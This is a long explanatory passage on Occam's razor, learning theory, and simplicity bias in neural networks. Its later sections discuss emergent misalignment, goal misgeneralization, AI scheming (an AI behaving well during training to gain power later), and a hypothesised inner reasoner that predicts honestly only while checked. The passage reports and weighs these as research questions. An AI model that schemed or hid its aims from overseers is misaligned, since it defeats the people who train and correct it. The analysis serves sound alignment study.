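Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior has almost no content, because any method a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit. He also doubts that simplicity explains the ideal prior's success. That prior eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some weight, and a prior that spread its weight quite differently would learn them too, as long as it left none out.

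### The Occam bound

Learning theory has a use for short descriptions that does not depend on the world being simple. Suppose an engineer fixes a code for writing down spam-sorting rules, in which no rule's description is the beginning of another's. The engineer then collects n marked emails, drawn independently from one unchanging source, and finds a rule that labels them all correctly and takes L bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's true error rate is at most

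(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A rule with a true error rate above ε has at most a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of labeling all n emails correctly, which is no more than e^(−εn). The engineer accepts a total probability δ of being misled and divides it among the rules, giving each rule of L bits a share of δ × 2^(−L). In a code of this kind, the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the bound.

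With 100,000 emails and a δ of 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the bound is (693 + 3) / 100,000, or about 0.7%. If the engineer had chosen another language, in which the same rule takes 50,000 bits, the bound would be about 35%. The rule makes the same mistakes in either case, so the choice of language affects only the error rate the engineer can guarantee.

The engineer has to fix the code before seeing the emails. A rule that stores all 100,000 labels will normally take at least 100,000 bits, which gives a bound of about 69%, worse than tossing a coin. After seeing the emails, the engineer could invent a language in which one bit encodes the whole table of labels, and the formula would give 0.004%. That figure would be meaningless, because the proof requires the engineer to assign the shares in advance.

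The bound proves that fixing a code in advance limits *overfitting*, in which a rule matches accidents of the training data that will not recur. There are 2^100,000 ways to label the emails, but at most 2^1,000 rules of 1,000 bits or fewer. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance that any of those rules would fit them all is at most one in 2^99,000, so an engineer who finds a short rule that fits can reject luck as the explanation.

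The bound does not prove that the world is simple. If no short rule describes spam, the engineer will not find one that fits, and the bound will give no useful guarantee. It also does not prove that short rules are better than long ones. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that the role of simplicity in such results was "only incidental". Pearl would have got the same results from any other set of rules of the same size, however long their descriptions.

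Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* develops this objection against a well-known 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. He proves a similar theorem for "Anti-Occam" methods, which favour complex hypotheses. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that he leaves out key elements of the methods in the original theorem, and that these elements make Anti-Occam methods impossible.

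For the bound above, however, Pearl is right, because the proof only needs the shares to add up to at most δ. An engineer could give the largest shares to a few long rules, but that would amount to writing a new code in which those rules are short.

The protection also covers only random errors. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that science strongly supports simplicity as a guard against noise but offers little support for it against systematic errors. If the people marking the emails always mistook one firm's newsletters for spam, a short rule could reproduce that mistake perfectly, and the bound would then guarantee that the rule keeps making it.

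### Simplicity as a sign of truth

Many people who use Occam's razor think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true because the world is simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a stopped watch, which is no use for telling the time even though it can happen to be right. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kevin Kelly (2005) asks how a fixed bias towards simplicity could help anyone find truths that may be complex. He considers the textbook answers "wishful, circular, or irrelevant".

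The language objection is even more damaging to this view, because "the world is simple" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a language. A defender could, for example, choose the notation of modern physics and claim that the laws of nature are short in it. That claim has a definite meaning, and the history of physics gives it some support. But the support is inductive, and physicists developed the notation partly to write down laws they had already found, so the shortness of those laws is much weaker evidence that undiscovered laws will also be short.

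### Simplicity as the efficient route

Kelly's own answer is that preferring simple theories gets an inquirer to the truth with fewer changes of mind. He compares it to taking a straight highway instead of back roads, which lead to the same place but have more turns. Someone who predicts green emeralds until a blue one appears changes their mind at most once. Someone who predicts blue from the third emerald onwards must drop that prediction if the emeralds stay green, and may have to change again if a blue one appears later.

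This argument requires a definition of simplicity that does not depend on language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that works by elimination.

1. Remove every hypothesis that some finite set of observations could prove, given the list of possibilities.
2. Do the same with the hypotheses that remain, and keep going until none can be removed.
3. Count a hypothesis as simpler the later it is removed.

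With the emeralds, the first blue stone would prove the date of the change, so all the dated hypotheses go in the first round. "All green" goes in the second, which makes it the simplest. It is a theorem that an inquirer who wants the fewest changes of mind in the worst case must always adopt either the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data or none.

Someone who grew up using the word "grue" would get the same ranking, because whether an observation proves a hypothesis does not depend on the words used to describe them. Kelly's account therefore avoids the language objection. It still depends on the list of possibilities, as the earlier comparison of rules for predicting emeralds did. It also does not apply directly to statistical hypotheses, since even a million tails in a row cannot strictly rule out a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Konstantin Genin and Kelly have extended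 parts of the theory to such cases.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* objects that the worst case treats nature as an adversary, an assumption that seems designed to make Occam's razor come out best. The reply is that Kelly wanted to explain in what sense the razor works without assuming a prior that already favours simplicity.

More seriously, efficiency gives no reason to believe the current theory. *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2022) argues that Kelly's justification therefore cannot support using even our best-tested theories for practical predictions. In the exercise example, a method that posits as few direct causes as possible would settle on the wrong graph and never have to revise it.

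### Simplicity as shorthand for background knowledge

Elliott Sober, who thought Hume had confused two claims about induction, takes a similar approach to Occam's razor. He denies that simplicity has a single, universal justification. He thinks that when a simpler hypothesis is more believable, the reason is some particular fact about the subject being studied.

Suppose two students hand in essays with the same twenty spelling mistakes. The simpler explanation is that they copied from one source, and it is also far more believable, because we know that people seldom make the same twenty mistakes independently. If the students had given the same twenty correct answers to an easy quiz, a single source would still be the simpler explanation but much less convincing. The difference comes from what we know about spelling and quizzes.

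The language objection has little force against this view, because the claim about spelling mistakes is the same in any vocabulary, and someone could collect essays to test it. But Sober's view gives no guidance to a learner that knows nothing about its subject. He thinks nobody is in that position, since inquiry always begins with some beliefs. This is plausible for people, but an AI starts only with what its designers and its training have given it.

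### Sterkenburg's "core argument"

Sterkenburg's defence in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* relies on the simplicity of a class of rules instead of a single rule. Its measure of simplicity is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

Rules of the form "spam if the email has more than t links" have a VC dimension of 1. Changing t can give any one email either label, but if one email has three links and another has ten, no such rule marks the first as spam and the second as genuine. Rules of the form "spam if the number of links is between s and t" have a VC dimension of 2. They can label those two emails in all four ways, but they can't label any three emails in every possible way, because no such rule marks the emails with the fewest and the most links as spam and the middle one as genuine.

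The number of cases needed for a given guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg concludes that engineers should express what they already know as the simplest class they can, because a simpler class has a better guarantee. Their knowledge has to limit how much they simplify, since otherwise the best choice would always be a class with only one rule, which leaves nothing to learn. When they know too little to settle on one small class, they can rank several and use a method that weighs a rule's errors against the VC dimension of its class. They then have to defend the ranking as their assumption.

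The VC dimension of a set of rules does not depend on the language used to describe them. It can also differ sharply from other measures of simplicity, such as the length of a formula or the number of adjustable parameters. For example, suppose we label each point x by whether sin(αx) is above or below zero. The formula is very short and has one adjustable parameter, α. But for any number n, some set of n points can be labelled in every possible way by changing α, so the VC dimension is infinite.

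The language objection therefore largely doesn't apply to Sterkenburg's argument, though he notes that language can matter again if someone redescribes the cases themselves. But the argument provides no basis for choosing between the rules "green" and "grue", because a class containing only "green" and a class containing only "grue" both have a VC dimension of zero. An engineer needs to know something about emeralds to make that choice.

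### Simplicity as inherited belief

Muhlstein accepts the language objection in full and concludes that no form of simplicity is privileged. He compares two equations for fitting a chart, the straight line y = Ax + b and the parabola y = x² + Ax + b. Both have two adjustable numbers, so they are equally complex by the usual measures. Each will predict some data better than the other, and the choice depends on what the researcher believes about the source of the data.

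According to Muhlstein, what seems simple to us reflects what earlier learners found out. He counts evolution, culture and science among these learners, and each learner starts from the conclusions of those before it. On this account, straight lines and unchanging colours seem simple because our ancestors and teachers lived in a world where those ideas worked. This would explain why Occam's razor so often succeeds even though no language is special. It does not show that the razor will succeed next time, since Hume's problem applies to a long chain of learners as much as to one.

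Muhlstein and Sober largely agree that a preference for simplicity draws on knowledge from elsewhere. Sober's approach seems more useful to a developer because it calls for stating that knowledge in each case, so that others can check it. A developer who measures simplicity with an ordinary programming language relies on a great deal of past experience, mostly with the problems programmers have worked on, without stating any of it. A language that gives short descriptions of orbits and spreadsheets may give very long ones of what a patient wants from treatment.

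## The preference for simple functions in trained neural networks

Engineers rarely write down a prior when they build a neural network, but they imply one when they choose how many layers it has and how to set the random starting values of its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute some function, meaning a complete assignment of answers to inputs, and many settings can compute the same function. The more settings that compute a function, the more likely a random draw of weights is to compute it.

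A miniature spam filter shows the effect. It adds up one number if the email has a link, another if the sender is unknown, and a third for every email, and marks the email as spam if the total is above zero. If each number can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them mark nothing as spam and four mark everything. Each of the other 11 gives a different function, such as "spam if it has a link". No setting gives "spam if it has a link or an unknown sender, but not both". The even weighting from the oatmeal example would give each of the 16 possible functions the same chance, but if the setting is picked at random, the function that marks nothing as spam has a chance of 12 in 27 and three functions have no chance.

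In a larger network, a simple function may depend on only a few of the weights. The rest can then take almost any value without changing the network's output, so a huge number of settings produce that function. A complicated function needs many more weights to have the right values.

### Measuring the prior

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated this prior for a network small enough to study in detail. Its inputs were seven-digit strings of zeros and ones, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions assigning yes or no to each input. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced. Since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, they used a standard compression method to estimate the complexity K of each function.

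The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), much like the weights in Solomonoff's prior. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled, and a randomly drawn function was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If it fell as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

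When Mingard and colleagues drew the starting weights from a range eight times as wide, complex functions dominated the draws because there are so many of them. By the researchers' estimate, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function.

The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random, with equal probability, does no better than chance. The network with the narrow range made far fewer errors than the one with the wide range when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

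Changing the range might also have changed how training proceeds, so the prior may not explain the better results. But Mingard and colleagues multiplied their measured prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and this predicted the main trends in what the trained networks learned. A wider range also led to more errors in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, but those networks were too large for the full calculation, so the explanation is less certain there.

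The objection that simplicity depends on a choice of language still applies to these results. The network's design takes the place of the language, and an engineer who changes the range of the starting weights changes how likely the network is to compute a given function. Mingard and colleagues suggest that neural networks succeed on so many scientific problems because their biases match something deep about nature. That may be true, but researchers have also spent decades keeping the designs that worked and dropping the others.

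### Architecture, optimiser or data

Developers find weights with an *optimiser* rather than by drawing them at random. The optimiser is usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The optimiser could have a bias of its own. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes this bias as the most common explanation of why large networks generalise, and the architectural explanation as an emerging view.

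Researchers can test the two explanations with a procedure called guess-and-check. They repeatedly draw random weights and keep only the networks that get every training example right. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way, without an optimiser, generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result to poor starting weights. They trained networks on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. The guess-and-check networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly. SGD scored 83.6% with the earlier team's starting weights, which were so large that training almost stopped once the network fit the examples. With standard starting weights, it scored 96.3%. Making the networks wider helped SGD but not guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit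 of width to the optimiser.

Random guessing would get 50% on this task. The architecture alone therefore accounts for most of the improvement over chance, and a well-run optimiser accounts for most of the rest. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and the two camps seem partly to be answering different questions.

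Sixteen images is a tiny training set, and guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical with more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further with a sampling method from statistical physics and networks whose weights could take only two values. They estimated how a typical network that fits all the training images performs on new ones, and compared it with gradient descent. These are the results for their basic network on all ten handwritten digits:

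| Training images | Typical random network | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But this conclusion depends on how one measures the gap. In the table, the random network makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as the network trained by gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the optimiser's advantage grows. On pictures of clothing, the same ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4.

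*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) strengthens the case for architecture with a proof about a learner that picks uniformly at random among all weight settings that fit the data, with no regard for simplicity. If some small network also explains the data, this learner's error is at most roughly proportional to wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep inside a large one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The bound is much smaller than the weight count would suggest because the large network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways. The proof helps only if a small explanation exists, which is an assumption about the data.

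The data also influence which solution a network finds. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes work by Kawata and colleagues on transformers that could solve a task either by looking up content or by relying on position. Only the first method works on new kinds of input. The transformers learned it when the training data were varied and relied on position when the data were repetitive, with a sharp switch in between. The relative influence of architecture, optimiser and data seems likely to vary across tasks. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), developers still match architectures and training methods to data largely by trial and error.

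### When a simple solution beats an accurate one

Guess-and-check considers only networks that make no training errors. In practice, a simple solution with a few errors may compete with a complicated one that has none. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, analyse this competition with *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings produce the same function. The theory treats a solution as a region of weight settings around a low point of the error. After n examples, the region's cost, or *free energy*, is roughly

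nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) per example, λ is its effective complexity, and log is the natural logarithm. A Bayesian learner gives a region a probability that falls exponentially with its cost, so a region that costs 5 less is about 150 times as probable.

The second term depends on how precisely a solution's weights must be set. After n examples, a setting stays competitive only if its loss is within about 1/n of the best in its region. If the loss rises with the square of a weight's distance from its best value, the range of acceptable values for that weight shrinks as 1/√n. For d such weights, the acceptable volume shrinks as n^(−d/2). The negative log of that volume grows as (d/2) log n, so λ is d/2 in this case. Weights that can vary without changing the loss add nothing to λ. A solution with a λ of 10 requires as much precision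 as one in which 20 weights must be set precisely.

Suppose a network could learn a simple proxy with L = 0.01 and λ = 10, or the exact rule with L = 0 and λ = 20.

| Examples (n) | Cost of the proxy | Cost of the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 + 69.1 = 79.1 | 138.2 |
| 5,000 | 50 + 85.2 = 135.2 | 170.3 |
| 9,118 | 91.2 + 91.2 = 182.4 | 182.4 |
| 20,000 | 200 + 99.0 = 299.0 | 198.1 |

The proxy wins until about 9,100 examples, although the exact rule fits the data better from the start. If the proxy's loss comes entirely from rare cases in which the two rules disagree, and those cases become ten times rarer, L falls to 0.001 and the exact rule wins only after about 117,000 examples. If the training data contain no such cases, the losses are equal and the proxy wins however much data the developer collects.

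The formula omits smaller terms and describes Bayesian learning. SGD instead follows a path through the weights and may stop somewhere else. There is some evidence that the two behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to a more complex and accurate one. In these experiments, however, the simpler solution worked on new problems, while the complex one had memorised the training tasks.

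### Shortcuts and unintended goals

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the simple solution to be the worse one when developers train an AI on human values. Following people's values may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rule of thumb could give the right answer on most training examples and need far fewer precisely set weights. A network could learn the rule of thumb even if only the intended behaviour fits the training data perfectly.

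Researchers have long studied a milder version called *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a pattern that works in the training data but not elsewhere. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes this to the preference for simple functions. In an example from *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a model that has seen only short sentences such as "the dogs play" could match the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun. After "the dogs near the donkey", matching the subject gives "play" and matching the nearest noun gives "plays". Finding the nearest noun is easier because it requires no knowledge of sentence structure. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades.

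In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can look like an unintended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner earned nearly the same reward as going to the cheese. The researchers varied the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, the mice kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. In another task, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the mice learned to go to the cheese instead of the dish once the two were apart in about 1% of mazes.

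A preference for simplicity could explain the difference, since the corner never moves, whereas finding a dish is much like finding cheese. But the researchers did not measure how complex the solutions were, and the tasks differ in other ways. Their theorem, which does not involve simplicity, shows that if mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are rare enough, a mouse that pursues the wrong goal can still score close to the maximum, so training does little to correct it. Training for much longer made the mice in the dish task only slightly more reliable. This fits poorly with the free-energy formula, in which enough examples eventually favour the accurate solution.

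Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by having a second program select mazes in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. The program picked out many of the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and mice trained this way learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the original mazes were like this. The designers still had to be able to reward the right behaviour in those mazes. In a third task, involving keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

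Language models can also generalise in unintended ways. In *emergent misalignment*, developers train a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. One possible explanation is that "behave badly" is a simpler rule than "behave badly only when writing code", but the cause is still in dispute, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that what the model had already learned affects the outcome. The optimiser's schedule seemed to matter less, as none of the 29 schedules tested produced better behaviour on unrelated questions while fitting the narrow task equally well.

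*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about any deep explanation. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but largely because they differed in length from the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour.

### Does simplicity predict an AI's goals?

Some alignment researchers apply similar reasoning to much more capable systems. They especially worry about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the arguments for expecting this.

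One argument for expecting schemers, AIs that play along during training to serve a long-term goal, is a counting argument. The general form, as *counting arguments in ai safety* describes it, is that if there are many more Xs than Ys and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to play along, but behaving well for the right reasons requires fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The simplicity argument adds that a schemer's goal can be as simple as training favours, while human values take a lot of detail to specify.

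In the free-energy formula, a successful schemer has the same L as an AI with the intended goals because it does equally well in training, so only λ can favour one over the other. If the schemer's λ were lower by 1, the odds in its favour would grow in proportion to n, reaching about a million to one after a million examples. But this argument leaves out that a schemer also has to recognise that it is in training and work out what its trainers want to see. This takes additional machinery, which could raise its λ above that of the honest system. Finding out which λ is lower would require measuring both.

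Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a counting argument of the same kind would prove that neural networks always overfit. Mingard's experiment shows why that conclusion is wrong. Nearly all of the 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training half do badly on the other half, but the network still learned simple targets because its prior over functions was very far from uniform.

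Critics of the essay reply that networks avoid overfitting partly because researchers tested them on new data and abandoned the designs that failed. The wide-range network in Mingard's experiment did overfit. An equivalent test for scheming would be much harder to build, since a schemer would try to pass it. This weakens the comparison with overfitting, but the counting argument still lacks a reason to treat all goals as equally likely.

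It is also unclear what makes a goal simple. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short in English, but a network does not store its goals in English, and ranking goals by their length in a different language would give a different order. Carlsmith himself calls discussions of simplicity in this area "often problematically vague". Belrose and Pope also reject *goal realism*, roughly the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside an AI, beyond its patterns of behaviour. Belrose later explained that they attacked this view because it offered the most plausible way to save the counting argument, and that they did not mean to deny that goals will describe some AIs well.

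A defender can reply that the argument does not have to be about goals. Both λ and the share of random weight settings that produce a function are properties of a network that do not depend on how people describe its behaviour. One could compare the weight settings that lead to honest behaviour everywhere with those that lead to honest behaviour only in training. This gives "simple" a definite meaning for a particular architecture and dataset, which answers the objection in principle. Researchers have estimated λ for small models, but the arguments about scheming do not rest on any such estimate.

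Carlsmith has also pointed out that counting and simplicity arguments ignore the path that training takes. A network might pick up a proxy goal early, when it is too limited to scheme, and later become capable enough to realise that behaving as its trainers want would protect that goal. This could happen even if the proxy were not the simplest goal, but it depends on whether networks acquire goals before they can reason about their own training.

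## When evidence corrects a built-in assumption and when it cannot

A programming language, a network design and a range of starting weights all favour some hypotheses over others before any data arrive. A common reply is that this hardly matters because enough data will correct a bad starting point, and often it does.

A Bayesian learner compares two hypotheses by their odds. Each observation multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a coin has heads on both sides, but the learner starts with odds of 2^100 to one (a 31-digit number) that it is fair. Each head is twice as probable if the coin is two-headed, so each toss halves those odds. After 100 tosses the odds are even, and after ten more they are about 1,000 to one that the coin is two-headed.

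Weaker evidence takes longer to overcome a prior. If the coin instead lands heads 60% of the time, an average toss favours the 60% hypothesis over a fair coin by a factor of only about 1.02, so overcoming the same prior would take roughly 3,400 tosses.

### What a broad prior guarantees

A prior P is *universal* if, for every prior Q that a computer can calculate, there is some constant c above zero such that, for every data sequence x,

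P(x) ≥ c × Q(x)

Solomonoff's prior has this property because it gives some weight to every program, including one that calculates Q. If we penalise each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, as in the argument for meta-induction, P's total penalty exceeds Q's by at most log₂(1/c) bits, however long the sequence is.

If c is 2^(−1000), the limit is 1,000 bits. A fifty-fifty prediction adds one bit of loss, and a certain prediction that comes true adds none. The learner may therefore make 1,000 fifty-fifty predictions where the better prior was correctly certain. Constants of this size are plausible, since 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of code, about two lines.

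A thousand poor predictions hardly matter for a chatbot trained on trillions of words, but a hospital system that faces a certain kind of decision once a month would need 83 years to make that many. The bound also limits only the total, so the worst predictions could all fall on the most important decisions.

### Zero priors and hypotheses that never disagree

No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised assigning at least a little probability to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

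The rule is hard to follow because, as Putnam showed, any prior a computer can calculate gives zero probability to some computable pattern, and because designers seldom notice the zeros they put in. The learner that predicted a courier's deliveries gave zero probability to a changing rate, and the miniature spam filter had no setting for "a link or an unknown sender, but not both". More deliveries or emails would not have added the missing hypotheses. Somebody has to notice that the predictions keep failing and change the model.

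When two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the prior odds never change. In the emerald example, the odds would stay at a billion to one until 2100, when a single newly found emerald could decide between the hypotheses, much as an experiment can distinguish two observationally equivalent causal graphs. A developer therefore needs to ask which observations would distinguish the hypotheses, and whether the system will get any of them before it has to act.

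### When every hypothesis is wrong

The learner with the two-headed coin had included the true possibility among those it considered. A model is *misspecified* when the true process is not among the possibilities it allows, as is usually the case outside textbooks. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a learner that considers only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four.

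If the true rate of heads is 60%, the learner settles on the 80% coin, the closer of the two wrong answers. After 1,000 tosses with about 600 heads, it favors that coin by odds of about 4^200 to one, and it will keep predicting 80% heads however many more tosses it sees.

If the true rate is 50%, the two answers are equally wrong and the learner never settles on either. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 100 or more about a third of the time. The learner then gives odds of at least 4^100 to one for whichever coin the tosses favor, though later tosses can reverse those odds. It will often be practically certain of something false, with no sign of the problem in its probabilities.

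Allowing every rate from 20% to 80% would solve this, but more complicated models can fail even when they include the best available answer. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which a result depended on four variables plus random noise, and a Bayesian learner had to find the formula from 50 candidate variables. The learner assumed that the noise had the same spread everywhere, but about half the cases were "easy", with every variable and the result at exactly zero, and the other half were noisier to compensate. The easy cases fit the correct formula perfectly, so one would expect them to be harmless.

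Although the learner had the correct formula among its hypotheses, its squared error was roughly three times what that formula would have given until it had about 100 cases. It favoured models with too many variables and overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data when there were 100 candidate variables. When the noise did have the same spread everywhere, the same learner performed very well, and the extra candidates made no difference.

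A bound much like the universality bound held throughout, so the learner did nearly as well as the best hypothesis, or better, when scored by the logarithmic penalty. It did this by mixing several poor hypotheses into a forecast that resembled none of them. The mixture gave good probabilities but bad estimates of the result, and the bound does not cover estimates.

As a remedy for wrong models, Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising each likelihood ratio to a power below 1, so that the data override the prior more slowly. With a power of one half, for example, evidence of four to one counts as only two to one. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power by checking how well each candidate would have predicted every case from the ones before it. In the main experiments, it did almost as well as ordinary updating when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong. They admit that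 they chose their example "evilly" and say that further study is needed to tell whether real data cause the same trouble.

### An agent that avoids the evidence

Suppose a program that recommends treatments assigns a very high probability to a drug being dangerous. It never recommends the drug, so its patients' records never show whether the drug is dangerous. As in performative prediction, the program influences the data it learns from.

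Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how extreme this can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can use it to study what would still go wrong for an agent with unlimited computing power.

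To build their *dogmatic prior*, Leike and Hutter start with any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer can follow, however foolish. They then define an environment, ν, that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior ξ would predict while the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell" and receives no reward ever again. The new prior combines the two:

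ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small number that the designer chooses, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. The expected reward for disobeying is then at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01, so the agent obeys whenever it expects a reward above 0.01 from following the policy. While it obeys, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the agent stays about 99% sure.

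Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets every third bit right, the agent will stick to it, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right.

They call such priors unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose. But the danger doesn't show up in the universality constant, c. The dogmatic prior is always at least ε/2 times the ordinary one, so c is 1/200 here, and a system that used the dogmatic prior only for prediction would lose fewer than eight bits in total compared with the ordinary prior. If that system watched someone else disobey and receive an ordinary reward, it would drop the hell hypothesis at once. The same prior can last forever in a system that acts on it, even though a system that only observes can correct it almost immediately.

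The proof requires a single environment that reproduces all of the agent's expectations. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), removes this requirement by pairing each possible environment with a modified copy that punishes the agent for departing from a prescribed policy, and giving the copy much more weight than the original.

There are exceptions. An agent that maximizes only its next reward is not deterred by the prospect of a lifetime in hell, and it does learn to predict the bits. Agents that plan further and further ahead also learn to act well in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent.

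Another remedy is to make the agent explore even when its prior advises against it. Leike and Hutter describe an agent by Tor Lattimore whose average performance approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up, regardless of the language behind its prior. However, that may be a trap, and the agent has to try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. A hospital could not let its program do this, but it could give the program evidence from clinical trials, or from doctors who do prescribe the drug.

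### A better prior inside a poor one

A dogmatic prior contains a harmful hypothesis only if someone deliberately adds it, but Christiano worries that a broad prior already contains harmful hypotheses that nobody added, and that the search for good predictions could rank them highest.

Mark Xu's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) starts from the fact that some programs in a broad prior are themselves learners with their own priors. He illustrates this with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which every letter or digit must appear ten times in a row. A program of 500 letters and digits would then take 5,000 characters to write directly. But Python has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, and the imaginary version exempts quoted text from the repetition, so the same program takes about 544 characters with that command. The shortest version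 of almost any program in the imaginary language is therefore ordinary Python inside that command.

Christiano thinks a prior over random programs is clumsy in a similar way, because an intelligent reasoner could improve on it before seeing any data, for instance by ruling out worlds in which nobody exists to make predictions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shortest program that predicts some data directly takes 1,200 bits. Another program uses 300 bits to describe a capable reasoner and 600 more to get the same predictions from the reasoner's better prior. The second program is 300 bits shorter, so the odds favour it by 2^300 to one, and the learner's predictions will come from the reasoner.

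That would be harmless if the reasoner aimed only to predict well. But like a schemer, it could have another goal and predict well only while someone was checking. Until it had something to gain from a false answer, we could not tell it apart from an honest predictor using the evidence.

Christiano believes that neural networks could have this problem too, because training also searches a very broad set of functions with a poor prior. His less dramatic concern is that an inner reasoner might do well only on questions whose answers people can check, which would put AIs that serve human aims at a disadvantage to AIs with simpler goals. He is unsure how serious either problem is in practice. His preferred solution is to start the system with a prior good enough that no inner reasoner could beat it.

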